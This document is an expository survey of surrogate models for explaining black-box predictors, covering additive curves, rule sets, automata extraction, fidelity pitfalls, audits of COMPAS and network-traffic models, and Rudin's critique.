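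An additive surrogate adds up one contribution from each feature:

$$\hat F(\mathbf{x}) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i).$$

The constant $h_0$ is the starting value, and the curve $h_i$ gives the contribution of feature $i$ at each of its values. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) fitted such curves to neural networks for tabular data. The curves have to reproduce $F(\mathbf{x})$, which is the network's output when it predicts a quantity and the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, when it is a classifier that gives the class probability $p$. The logit is used because it can take any value, whereas contributions to a probability could add up to more than 1.

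In an invented example, a network estimates the risk that a pneumonia patient will die. The surrogate starts at −2, an age of 80 adds 1.5 and a low blood oxygen level adds 0.5. The total is 0, which corresponds to a 50% probability of death. If the patient's oxygen level were normal and added nothing, the total would be −0.5 and the probability 38%. The two curves show these contributions for every age and every oxygen level.

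Training chooses the curves that minimise the average squared difference between the surrogate and the network over $T$ inputs:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(F(\mathbf{x}^t) - \hat F(\mathbf{x}^t)\big)^2.$$

The method needs only the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Tan and colleagues built the curves in two ways. The tree version builds each curve from many short decision trees that test only one feature, and training cycles through the features. The spline version smoothly joins pieces of cubic curves. Trees follow sudden jumps better than splines, but their curves can be jagged where data are sparse.

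Tan and colleagues compared both versions with three other ways of drawing a curve for each feature. Partial dependence sets a feature to one value in every example, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for other values. Shapley values use a rule from game theory to divide a single prediction among the features. The gradient method multiplies each feature's value by the gradient of the output. The last two explain single predictions, so Tan and colleagues averaged their results over all examples that shared a feature value.

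The table gives the root-mean-square difference between each explanation's numerical outputs and those of a network with two hidden layers of 512 units. Lower values mean higher fidelity.

| Explanation | Bike rentals | Loan scores | Telescope data | Pneumonia | Credit (FICO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled curves, trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Distilled curves, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
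| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The distilled curves had the lowest error on all five datasets, partly because training minimises the same squared error that the comparison measures. The advantage was large on loan scores and negligible on the credit data, where many of the curves were almost straight lines. Averaging also puts Shapley values at a disadvantage. On bike rentals, averaging the Shapley values for individual examples into curves raised their error against the true labels from 0.37 to 1.02. Averaged gradients can fail badly. On the telescope data, a smaller network had gradients beyond ±1,000 at 16 points, which raised the fidelity error to 35.4.

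### Testing whether the curves describe the network

A low error doesn't show that the curves are right in detail, so Tan and colleagues also changed the training data in known ways and checked whether the curves changed to match. For the pneumonia data, they replaced blood oxygen and breathing rate with a few broad ranges defined by medical experts and trained a network on these ranges. They then trained the surrogate to predict the network's outputs from the original continuous measurements. The surrogate's curves had steps at the experts' cut-points, although only the network had been trained on the ranges. In the bike data, they added 1 to the number of rentals wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, and the retrained network's humidity curve rose by about 1 over that range.

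Tan and colleagues also used a formula with ten features, two of which had no effect. A large network learned it with an error of 0.14, and a small one with an error of 0.48. The small network's surrogate had less accurate curves than the large network's, as expected if a surrogate describes the network rather than the data. They then picked inputs where the large network's curves departed from the true formula. The network's error was higher at those inputs, so the curves had correctly shown where it made mistakes.

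The curves showed one unexpected pattern in the credit network. The designers of the credit dataset expected 16 features to have a consistently rising or falling effect, and 15 of them did. The exception was the time since a person last opened an account. The designers expected the output to fall as this time increased, but the curve rose. When Tan and colleagues varied this feature in the network's own inputs, the output rose for 70% of the examples. The curve therefore matched the network's average behaviour but misdescribed the other 30% of examples.

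### When features act together

Additive curves cannot represent an effect that depends on two features at once. Suppose that a model's output is $x_1x_2$, and that each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Since each feature has only two values, any additive surrogate has the form $a + bx_1 + cx_2$. Its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1x_2 - a - bx_1 - cx_2)^2\big] = 1 + a^2 + b^2 + c^2,$$

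because all the cross-terms average to zero. The error is smallest when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model's output | Best additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Both curves are flat, so a reader who saw only the curves would conclude that neither feature matters, although the two features together determine the output completely. Measuring fidelity would reveal the failure, because the surrogate's error of 1 equals the whole variance of the output.

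A milder version appeared in the experiments of Tan and colleagues, who added three interactions, one of them $x_1x_2$, to their artificial formula. The curve for $x_2$ did not change, because the product averages to zero when $x_1$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Another interaction, $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$, averages to $1/(2|x_4|+1)$ over $x_3$, which added a visible peak to the curve for $x_4$. An additive surrogate therefore captures only the part of an interaction that remains after averaging. Adding the interactions raised the fidelity error from about 0.08 to 0.35.

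The remedy is to add terms for pairs of features:

$$\hat F(\mathbf{x}) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} h_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

In the example, a single term $h_{12}(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ makes the surrogate exact. In the bike data, pairwise terms reduced the surrogate's error from 0.98, measured against actual rentals, to 0.60. The network's own error against actual rentals was 0.38. One of the pairwise terms combined the time of day with whether it was a working day. Demand peaked from 7 to 9 a.m. and 5 to 7 p.m. on working days, but from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. at weekends. A single curve for the time of day would have blended the two patterns.

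Adding interaction terms makes the explanation harder to read. The bike data have 12 features, and therefore 12 curves, but 66 possible pairs and 220 possible triples. Each pair also needs a surface or a family of curves instead of one line. The time of day and the type of day also interacted with temperature, so even the pairwise terms were incomplete. Another option is to divide the inputs into regions and draw separate curves in each. In the example, the output is $x_2$ when $x_1 = +1$ and $-x_2$ when $x_1 = -1$, so two sets of curves would be enough.

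When a model contains interactions, more than one set of curves can be reasonable. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2023) shows that partial dependence, Shapley values, gradients and distillation each distribute interactions among the curves differently. Correlated features cause the same problem even when the model is additive. If two features always have equal values, an output of $2x_1$ could also be written as $x_1 + x_2$, and both forms would fit any data equally well. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) makes the treatment of interactions an explicit choice. Its $n$-Shapley values explain a prediction with interaction terms for up to $n$ features. As $n$ increases, they go from ordinary Shapley values to a complete decomposition of the model.

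In a user study, Tan and colleagues found that machine-learning practitioners worked better with additive explanations than with non-additive ones such as trees, even though the non-additive ones tended to have higher fidelity. Participants distrusted linear models as too simple and struggled with the complexity of large trees, but had neither problem with the additive curves. More recent work often trains an additive model to make the predictions itself, so fidelity to a black box is no longer a concern. People may still not understand the model, though, and *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) repeats an older warning that interpretability "is not a monolithic concept".

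### Comparing a risk score with real outcomes

Additive surrogates are more practical than trees for comparing two models. Two additive models have a curve for each feature they share, so an auditor can subtract one curve from the other, while two trees may use different tests in a different order. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, used this property to audit risk-scoring models that they could not query. They had only records of people's features, scores and later outcomes.

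The method trains two additive models on the same records. The surrogate reproduces the risk score, and the outcome model predicts the real outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted. If the surrogate's curve is higher than the outcome model's at some value of a feature, the score assigns more risk there than the outcomes support. The two models must use the same scale, so Tan and colleagues first transformed any score that did not rise evenly with the observed risk. They also calculated confidence intervals for the gap between the curves, to separate real differences from noise.

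The first tests used scores whose construction was at least partly known. One was a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It uses three features with weights of 3, 1 and 1, and the surrogate recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. Another was a risk score used by the Chicago police, who had released 16 features and stated that the score used eight of them. The surrogate's curves for the other eight, including race and sex, were flat.

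Tan and colleagues then applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, using records that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a county in Florida. The surrogate and the outcome model agreed on the effect of previous offences and, between the ages of 20 and 70, on the effect of age. They disagreed on other points:

- COMPAS assigned low risk to people aged 18 and 19, whereas the outcomes suggested that their risk was among the highest.
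- It assigned African Americans more risk, and white people less, than the outcomes supported.
- It assigned women more risk, and men less, than the outcomes supported.

The outcome data may also be biased, since past discrimination can affect who gets arrested. Some groups were small. Only 3% of the records were of people aged 18 to 20, and 19% were of women.

Fidelity was a more serious problem. The surrogate's typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A random forest did no better, so the additive form was not the cause. Adding 3,000 records reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked features that COMPAS uses. To test this, they compared the surrogate's errors with those of the outcome model. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the two models should tend to make large errors on the same people. The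 correlation between the two sets of errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for three other scores.

Tan and colleagues deliberately included race among the surrogate's inputs, because a score that doesn't use race can still treat racial groups differently through correlated features such as income. A gap between the curves therefore doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. If COMPAS relies on a feature that the surrogate lacks and that correlates with race, the surrogate may attribute some of that feature's effect to race.

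### Formulas and sets of rules

A symbolic surrogate approximates the black box with a formula. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (Crabbe, Zame and colleagues, 2020) builds this formula as a sum $\sum_k g_k(\mathbf{v}_k \cdot \mathbf{x})$, where each term applies a function $g_k$ to a weighted sum of all the features. Such a sum can express interactions that a sum of single-feature curves misses, since $x_1x_2 = \frac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \frac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2$. The algorithm adds one term at a time to reduce the remaining error, readjusting the earlier terms after each addition. It chooses each $g_k$ from the Meijer G-functions, a large family that includes polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and sines. In tests on five datasets with two types of black-box model, the formulas reproduced more than 95% of the variance in the model's outputs in nine of the ten cases, and 48 of 50 formulas had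 at most three terms. On wine quality, one formula had about 96% fidelity by this measure, but the network it approximated explained only 18% of the variance in the true ratings. Short formulas are not always readable. In one two-term formula for the wine network, neither function had a familiar form, so Crabbe and colleagues explained it locally, using simple approximations near a single wine. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) makes the same objection to Meijer G-functions and builds its formulas from simpler functions. Crabbe and colleagues also warn that their continuous formulas may not suit models with sudden jumps, such as random forests.

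Rules are closer to ordinary language. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues distil a classifier into a two-level set of rules. An outer condition selects a group of inputs, and inner rules assign classes within that group. For patients over 50, for example, one rule might predict depression in those who smoke and sleep badly, and another might predict good health in those who exercise. Unlike the branches of an if-then-else chain, the rules have no order, so a reader can understand one without first working through the others.

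A patient over 50 who smokes, sleeps badly and exercises satisfies both of these rules, which give opposite answers. A patient who does none of these things satisfies neither. The algorithm therefore has to consider more than fidelity when it chooses a set of rules $R$. Leaving out constants, it minimises

$$\lambda_1 P(R) + \lambda_2 F(R) + \lambda_3 O(R) - \lambda_4 C(R) + \lambda_5 D(R),$$

where the weights $\lambda$ set the importance of each term:

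- $P$ is the total number of conditions in the rules.
- $F$ counts the features that appear in both outer conditions and inner rules.
- $O$ is the overlap, which counts the inputs that satisfy both rules of a pair, added up over all pairs.
- $C$ is the number of inputs that satisfy at least one rule.
- $D$ is the disagreement, which counts, for each rule, the inputs that satisfy it but receive a different class from the black-box model.

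The user also limits the number of rules, the number of outer conditions and the length of any condition. The formula must include coverage because an empty set of rules has no disagreement and no overlap.

Suppose all the weights are 1 and the algorithm considers a new rule with three conditions. The rule covers ten patients whom no other rule covers, and the black-box model disagrees with it on four of them. The total changes by $3 + 4 - 10 = -3$, so the rule is worth adding. If the weight on conditions were 3, the change would be $9 + 4 - 10 = +3$, and the algorithm would leave the rule out. A user who wants shorter explanations therefore gets less coverage or less fidelity.

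Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so the algorithm starts with one rule and improves the set by adding, exchanging and deleting rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues cite a guarantee that the result scores at least about a fifth of the best possible score. That guarantee means little here because they add large constants to the score to keep every term positive, so even an empty set of rules gets almost the maximum score unless the weight on coverage is enormous.

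The experiments are better evidence. On records of about 33,000 people, some with depression, the two-level rules agreed with a five-layer network on about 85% of cases, using an average of ten conditions per rule. Competing methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule to match that agreement. The rules covered 95% to 98% of the people, and 1% to 2% fell under more than one rule. In a study with 33 participants, those who used the two-level rules answered 94.5% of questions about the model correctly and took 160 seconds on average. Users of an ordinary set of rules scored 89.2% in 231 seconds, and users of an if-then-else chain scored 83.7% in 369 seconds.

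Users can also choose the features in the outer conditions, for example to see how the model treats smokers. Eleven more participants, given rules arranged around the features in each question, scored 98.3% in 78 seconds. But if the rules match the network 85% of the time, a person who applies them perfectly would still be wrong about the network in roughly one case in seven.

### Automata from recurrent networks

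Trees, curves and rules take a fixed list of features. A recurrent network takes a sequence of any length and updates its hidden state after each symbol. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has only a finite number of states. It starts in a fixed state, moves to another state or stays in the same one after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. An automaton with few states is easy to draw and follow.

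*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts automata with L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* uses two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string, and the network's output is the answer. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every string. If they disagree, the answer must include a counterexample, which is a string on which they differ.

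A network might accept only strings of zeros and ones with an even number of ones. L\* starts with the empty string and then tries each symbol. The network accepts the empty string and "0" but rejects "1", so the automaton must have at least two states. L\* then extends "1" by each symbol.

| String | Number of ones | Network's answer | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | accept | even |
| 0 | 0 | accept | even |
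| 1 | 1 | reject | odd |
| 10 | 1 | reject | odd |
| 11 | 2 | accept | even |

The table determines an automaton that starts in the even state, stays in its current state when it reads a 0 and switches states when it reads a 1. L\* has found this automaton with five membership queries. If the network has learned the task perfectly, an equivalence query finds no counterexample.

Now suppose the network wrongly rejects "1111". An equivalence query could return that string. L\* had assigned the empty string and "11" to the same state, but appending "11" to each gives different answers, since the network accepts "11" and rejects "1111". L\* therefore splits the even state and continues querying.

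Membership queries need only the network's outputs, but equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer to an equivalence query by building a second automaton from the network's hidden states. They start with all hidden states in one region and trace strings through both automata until the two conflict. They then run the relevant strings through the network to find out which automaton is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L\* receives a counterexample, and if the second one is wrong, they split one of its regions in two. In the example, the hidden states after the empty string and after "1" start in the same region, which has to be split because the network's outputs differ.

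Every counterexample is genuine because the network has classified it. Finding no counterexample does not prove that the proposed automaton matches the network, since the two automata may agree with each other but both differ from the network. The search also stops if it reaches a time limit, and the user then receives the latest proposal.

The method worked well on networks that had learned simple tasks. It recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages. With randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the language the network was trained on in 36 of 54 cases. An older approach, which divides each hidden value's range into equal intervals before searching, often produced more than 60,000 states and did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

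Reading the hidden states made a large difference on a harder task, recognising balanced parentheses. When equivalence queries used the hidden states, the automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings and handled parentheses nested eight deep. When Weiss and colleagues instead searched for counterexamples by testing random strings, using only the networks' outputs, agreement was 87% for one network and 94% for another, and the automata handled nesting only two or three deep. No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth, so each new counterexample raised the depth the automaton could handle by only one level.

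The search also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings of parentheses correctly, but the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, was correct on all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that this network accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random testing for 400 seconds found no such errors.

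However, the extraction failed to explain the email network. After about three minutes it produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small automaton could represent the network's behaviour. The counterexamples were still useful because each was confirmed on the network itself, so they did not depend on how faithful the surrogate was.

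### Explanatory graphs of convolutional networks

Convolutional networks classify images by passing small filters over them, and a single filter may respond to several parts of an object, such as a horse's head and neck. In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) separate these responses into a graph. Each node stands for one part, and each edge links parts in neighbouring layers that appear together in a stable spatial arrangement. The algorithm works down from the top layer, keeping the responses whose positions relative to the parts above stay similar from image to image. It needs no labels for the parts, but it does need access to the network's hidden layers. Training fits the graph to the hidden responses and not to the network's answers, so the graph is not strictly a surrogate. A node may consistently mark a horse's ear without affecting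 the classification. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018) calls the graph "just a rough representation" of the network's knowledge and notes that it handles textures poorly. *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (2021) comes closer to explaining the answer by searching for the visual patterns most informative about the network's decision and the likely paths between them. Because a full graph can contain thousands of patterns, the method shows the reader only a small part of it.

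## How far a surrogate can be trusted to describe the model

Fidelity is the average agreement between a surrogate and a model on one set of inputs. The two may agree on those inputs for different reasons, in which case they may disagree on other inputs.

### What a fidelity figure covers

Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant who has missed a payment and approves everyone else. Among 10,000 past applicants, missed payments and overdrafts usually occur together. An auditor's records leave out missed payments, so the surrogate learns to refuse applicants who have an overdraft.

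| | Overdraft | No overdraft |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 2,900 | 100 |
| No missed payment | 100 | 6,900 |

The model and the surrogate give the same answer for 9,800 applicants, so fidelity is 98%. The bank then starts lending in a country where half of all applicants have an overdraft, whether or not they have missed a payment. If A and B are independent and occur with probabilities $a$ and $b$,

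$$\text{fidelity} = ab + (1-a)(1-b),$$

which equals 0.5 whenever $b = 0.5$. Fidelity falls to 50%, although neither the model nor the surrogate has changed.

The original 98% is also an average over very different applicants. If 150 of the 200 disagreements are among the 300 self-employed applicants, fidelity for that group is 50%.

The auditor's records might also include recent changes of address (feature C), which might match missed payments in 98% of cases too. A surrogate that used C would then be as faithful as the one that used B. The two would explain the model differently, and fidelity would give no reason to prefer either. Even a fidelity of 100% would show only that the features coincided in the available records. A better test, if the auditor can query the model, is to add an overdraft to an application and change nothing else. In this example, the model's answer would stay the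 same.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) makes explicit that a surrogate's fidelity depends on the data. It writes fidelity as $\phi_{\text{fid}}(g; U)$, where $g$ is the surrogate and $U$ is the set of inputs on which people will use it.

### Surrogates that change from run to run

When two features predict the model's answers about equally well, a few sampled inputs can decide which one a surrogate tree tests first, and every later test depends on that choice. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that people's understanding of a model may then depend more on the data used to grow the tree than on the model. It proposes generating enough artificial inputs that a repeat run would very probably produce the same tree.

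*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) measures stability by repeating the distillation 100 times and counting how often each structure appears. It suggests that methods which build a surrogate step by step are harder to stabilise, because each choice depends on the ones before it. A stable surrogate can still be wrong. If overdrafts matched the bank's decisions slightly better than changes of address did, every run on enough data would choose overdrafts, even if the model actually relied on changes of address.

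### Students that fail to match their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested whether a more flexible surrogate is enough to fix low fidelity by giving the student network the same architecture as its teacher. Such a student is no more readable than the teacher, but it could match the teacher perfectly, since it could have the same weights. Any disagreement between them must therefore have a cause other than lack of capacity.

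Distillation worked as expected on MNIST. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 digits. After training on the full set of 60,000 digits and several hundred thousand other handwritten characters, the student agreed with it on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, both networks were larger and agreement stayed below 80%, even after Stanton and colleagues added artificial images from a generator. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, the best training method reached 86%.

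Even these figures overstate how much the student had learned from its own teacher. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, as the limits on the MNIST soft tree's fidelity showed. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained students to imitate a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

Stanton and colleagues tested whether students fail to match their teachers because they have too little data or the wrong data. They trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100 and students on the same half, the other half or both. Students trained on the other half were more faithful than those trained on the teacher's half, but the best agreement between student and teacher was still only about 85%.

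The students also failed to match the teacher on the images used to train them. For a smaller network, agreement on training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student part of the way towards the teacher, with weights

$$\theta_s = \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_r,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the teacher's weights and $\theta_r$ are random ones. When $\lambda$ was 0.25 or less, training settled on a poor solution. At 0.375 it reached almost 100% agreement. A perfect match existed all along, but training from a random start did not find it.

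Low fidelity therefore doesn't prove that a model is too complicated for the chosen kind of surrogate. The evidence applies most directly to surrogates trained by gradient descent, such as soft decision trees. Tree-growing algorithms search differently and fail in their own ways.

### Agreement that disappears on new data

Researchers often simplify part of a network and study the simplified version. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simplified versions of transformers, the networks behind current language models, still behave like the originals on unfamiliar data. A transformer represents each position in a text by lists of numbers called keys and queries, and compares these to determine which earlier positions to use.

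Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening bracket. They reduced the keys and queries to the few dimensions that captured most of the variation across 1,000 training strings. With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions in nearly 100% of cases when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

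The simplified keys and queries seem to have kept coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail. These features were enough to reproduce the model's answers on familiar strings, much as overdrafts were enough in the bank's old records.

Another simplification made the transformer use only the earlier position with the highest score. This version was faithful on new bracket patterns, but on strings nested more deeply than those in training it was slightly more accurate than the original. Depending on the simplification, a researcher could have underestimated or overestimated how accurate the original is on unfamiliar strings.

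Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers trained to complete Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although more deeply nested Java caused no clear drop. One component mattered most for predicting words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying it reduced agreement on those words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. These models were still small. Each experiment also simplified only one component and kept the rest of the original network, so the results are indirect evidence about separately trained surrogates.

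Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested a linear surrogate for a neural network in a small study of California house prices. Both models were trained on districts in the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity, the share of variance in the network's predictions that the surrogate reproduced, was about 0.65 for those districts and for the richest tenth, but only 0.289 for the poorest tenth. In the richest tenth, the network's errors grew so much that the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, yet fidelity did not reveal this because it stayed about the same.

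Training can make a surrogate more robust to shifts in the data. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020), fidelity fell by 13% to 19% on shifted data for LIME and SHAP, two common methods for explaining single predictions, but by only 0% to 7% for surrogates trained to withstand such shifts. Those that used a single simple model for all inputs were easier to read but had lower fidelity than the other methods.

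### Decision trees that exposed shortcuts

Surrogates have nevertheless helped researchers find real faults in models. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee and used it to examine seven published models for analysing network traffic. Trustee grows a decision tree on a sample of the model's answers, adds corrected examples where the tree was wrong, and repeats the process. It then keeps the most faithful tree and prunes it to the few branches that cover the most inputs. Because different samples give different trees, Trustee builds several and returns the one that agrees best with the rest. When Jacobs and colleagues ran it 50 times without this last step, a few trees agreed with the others only about 80% of the time on average.

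One published model, a neural network, classified encrypted traffic as VPN (sent through a virtual private network) or ordinary. It read the first 784 bytes of each session, and its reported precision and recall were at least 99.9%. A decision tree with just three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, reproduced all its decisions on the test data. Those bytes lie in the headers that precede the traffic itself. In the dataset, ordinary samples always had an Ethernet header and about 90% of VPN samples did not, so the same byte position held unrelated information in the two classes.

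Jacobs and colleagues checked the tree by altering those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. If the network had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified every VPN sample. They then altered wider ranges of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Network's average F₁ score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32–63 | 0.856 |
| 0–63 | 0.734 |
| 0–127 | 0.398 |

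Altering the three bytes had no effect, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity had picked out bytes that the network did not need. But the tree had drawn attention to the headers, and the wider alterations confirmed that the network relied heavily on the start of each sample. Scrambling 128 bytes also makes a sample less like real traffic, which may explain some of the drop.

The second model, a random forest, detected several kinds of attack, including Heartbleed, which tricks a server into leaking the contents of its memory. The unpruned tree had 899 nodes, but a version pruned to three branches identified every Heartbleed sample by the size of the server's largest packet. After removing that feature, Jacobs and colleagues found that the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well. The recorded attacks had all kept their connections open, which made this time unusually long.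 Jacobs and colleagues then generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection after the leak, and the forest detected none of them. The new attacks used the same packet sizes as the old ones, so the pruned tree would presumably still have caught them. The experiment exposed a serious weakness in the forest, but the tree no longer described how the forest classified these attacks.

The tree for an intrusion detector with 4,480 features mainly tested a packet's time-to-live field, which limits how many network hops the packet can make. Attacks in the dataset came from outside the network and harmless traffic from inside, so this field revealed which traffic was an attack. Jacobs and colleagues removed it and other prominent fields and retrained the detector, which still had an F₁ score of 0.990 when only one field remained. The dataset evidently contains many shortcuts, although retraining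 can't show which of them the original detector used. Jacobs and colleagues also tested the original detector on traffic from a university campus. Its average F₁ score was 0.282, compared with 0.999 on the original dataset, and it recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows.

The most direct confirmation came from Kitsune, a system that gives unusual traffic a high anomaly score. A pruned tree reproduced 94% of the variance in Kitsune's scores using only the volume of packets in two time windows. Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the requests from infected devices in a recorded attack to reduce the volume. The scores fell into the range for harmless traffic, as the tree predicted.

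### Rudin's objection

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that surrogates should not be used to justify decisions about people's health or liberty. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, because people could use the surrogate instead. Any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a defendant can't tell whether their own explanation is wrong.

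Rudin also objects that a surrogate may reproduce a model's answers using different features. Her example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a score that predicts the risk of reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

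She proposes using a readable model from the start instead. When the features are meaningful, as in most tables of personal records, she finds that readable models are usually about as accurate as complex ones. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a short list of rules performed equally well on data from the same Florida county. The rules predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

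Readable models can also help people improve the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the models helped Rudin and her collaborators correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. Rudin proposes banning black-box models for some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

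An auditor often can't follow this advice, because the model is already in use or belongs to someone else. Tan and colleagues, for example, had only records of COMPAS scores. Rudin accepts that companies profit from keeping models secret and sees policy as the only remedy. Until policy changes, a surrogate may be the only available description of the whole model.

Jacobs and colleagues reply that readable models are generally impractical for network traffic because the patterns are too complex, but their own results weaken this claim. A tree with three tests matched the VPN network on its test data, and earlier researchers had found that a simple statistical method detected the Kitsune attack about as well as Kitsune. In both cases, the complex model's high score depended on patterns that a simple model could also use.

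A surrogate can suggest hypotheses about the model, as Ras and colleagues recommend. If researchers test each hypothesis on the model itself, a wrong one wastes an experiment but need not mislead them, as the three VPN bytes show. One confirmed fault can be enough to reject a model, but finding none does not prove the model sound. A surrogate that looks faithful can also hide a model's use of a sensitive feature. A list of hypotheses is also of little help to a defendant who needs the correct reason for one decision.

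### Guarantees of fidelity

Some researchers try to guarantee a surrogate's fidelity instead of measuring its average on test data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* contrasts fidelity on a finite set of points with exact equality on every input, and notes that intermediate guarantees are possible.

One such guarantee limits the largest error anywhere in a chosen range of inputs. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) trains surrogates with such a limit. In the loan example, if the limit allowed no wrong answers, a single applicant with an overdraft and no missed payment would violate it, however rare such applicants were. But the guarantee holds only if an optimisation algorithm finds the largest error. Finding it becomes much harder as the number of features grows, so the method may be practical only for small problems.

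*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), which covers explanations more generally, proves that two models can match on accuracy, calibration and every other prediction-based certificate while their explanations differ in fidelity. It therefore proposes a separate certificate for the explanation, with a lower limit on its faithfulness and an upper limit on its instability. The certificate covers only the operating conditions where both limits hold. Where no guarantee is available, *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends marking the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

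### Surrogates for language models

Many language models are available only through a web service, so researchers study open models and hope that the results carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The experiment directly measures whether models that give the same answers also respond to the same parts of the input, although the open models are not readable surrogates.

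The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each model, $\ell$ is the logarithm of the odds of one answer over the other, and $\Delta\ell$ is the change in $\ell$ when the researchers remove one sentence from the prompt. For a surrogate $S$ and a target $T$, they calculated

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T),$$

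where $r^2$ is the squared correlation. The median over all pairs of models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences.

The higher figure is partly due to both models answering correctly. Agreement on predictions between one Llama model and GPT-4o was 0.66 over all questions, but Chlenski and colleagues found that it was only 0.42 on questions whose answer was true and 0.35 on those whose answer was false. When both models in a pair were right, the gap between the two measures could reverse. Stanton and colleagues had found the same problem in image classifiers, where shared accuracy can be mistaken for fidelity.

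Access to a model's internal values did not solve the problem. Attention patterns, which show how strongly a model weights each part of a prompt, were very similar across the open models (median agreement of 0.904 for average attention), but they were almost no use for predicting which sentences changed the answer when removed. Removing sentences tests each one's effect directly and needs only the probabilities that some web services provide.

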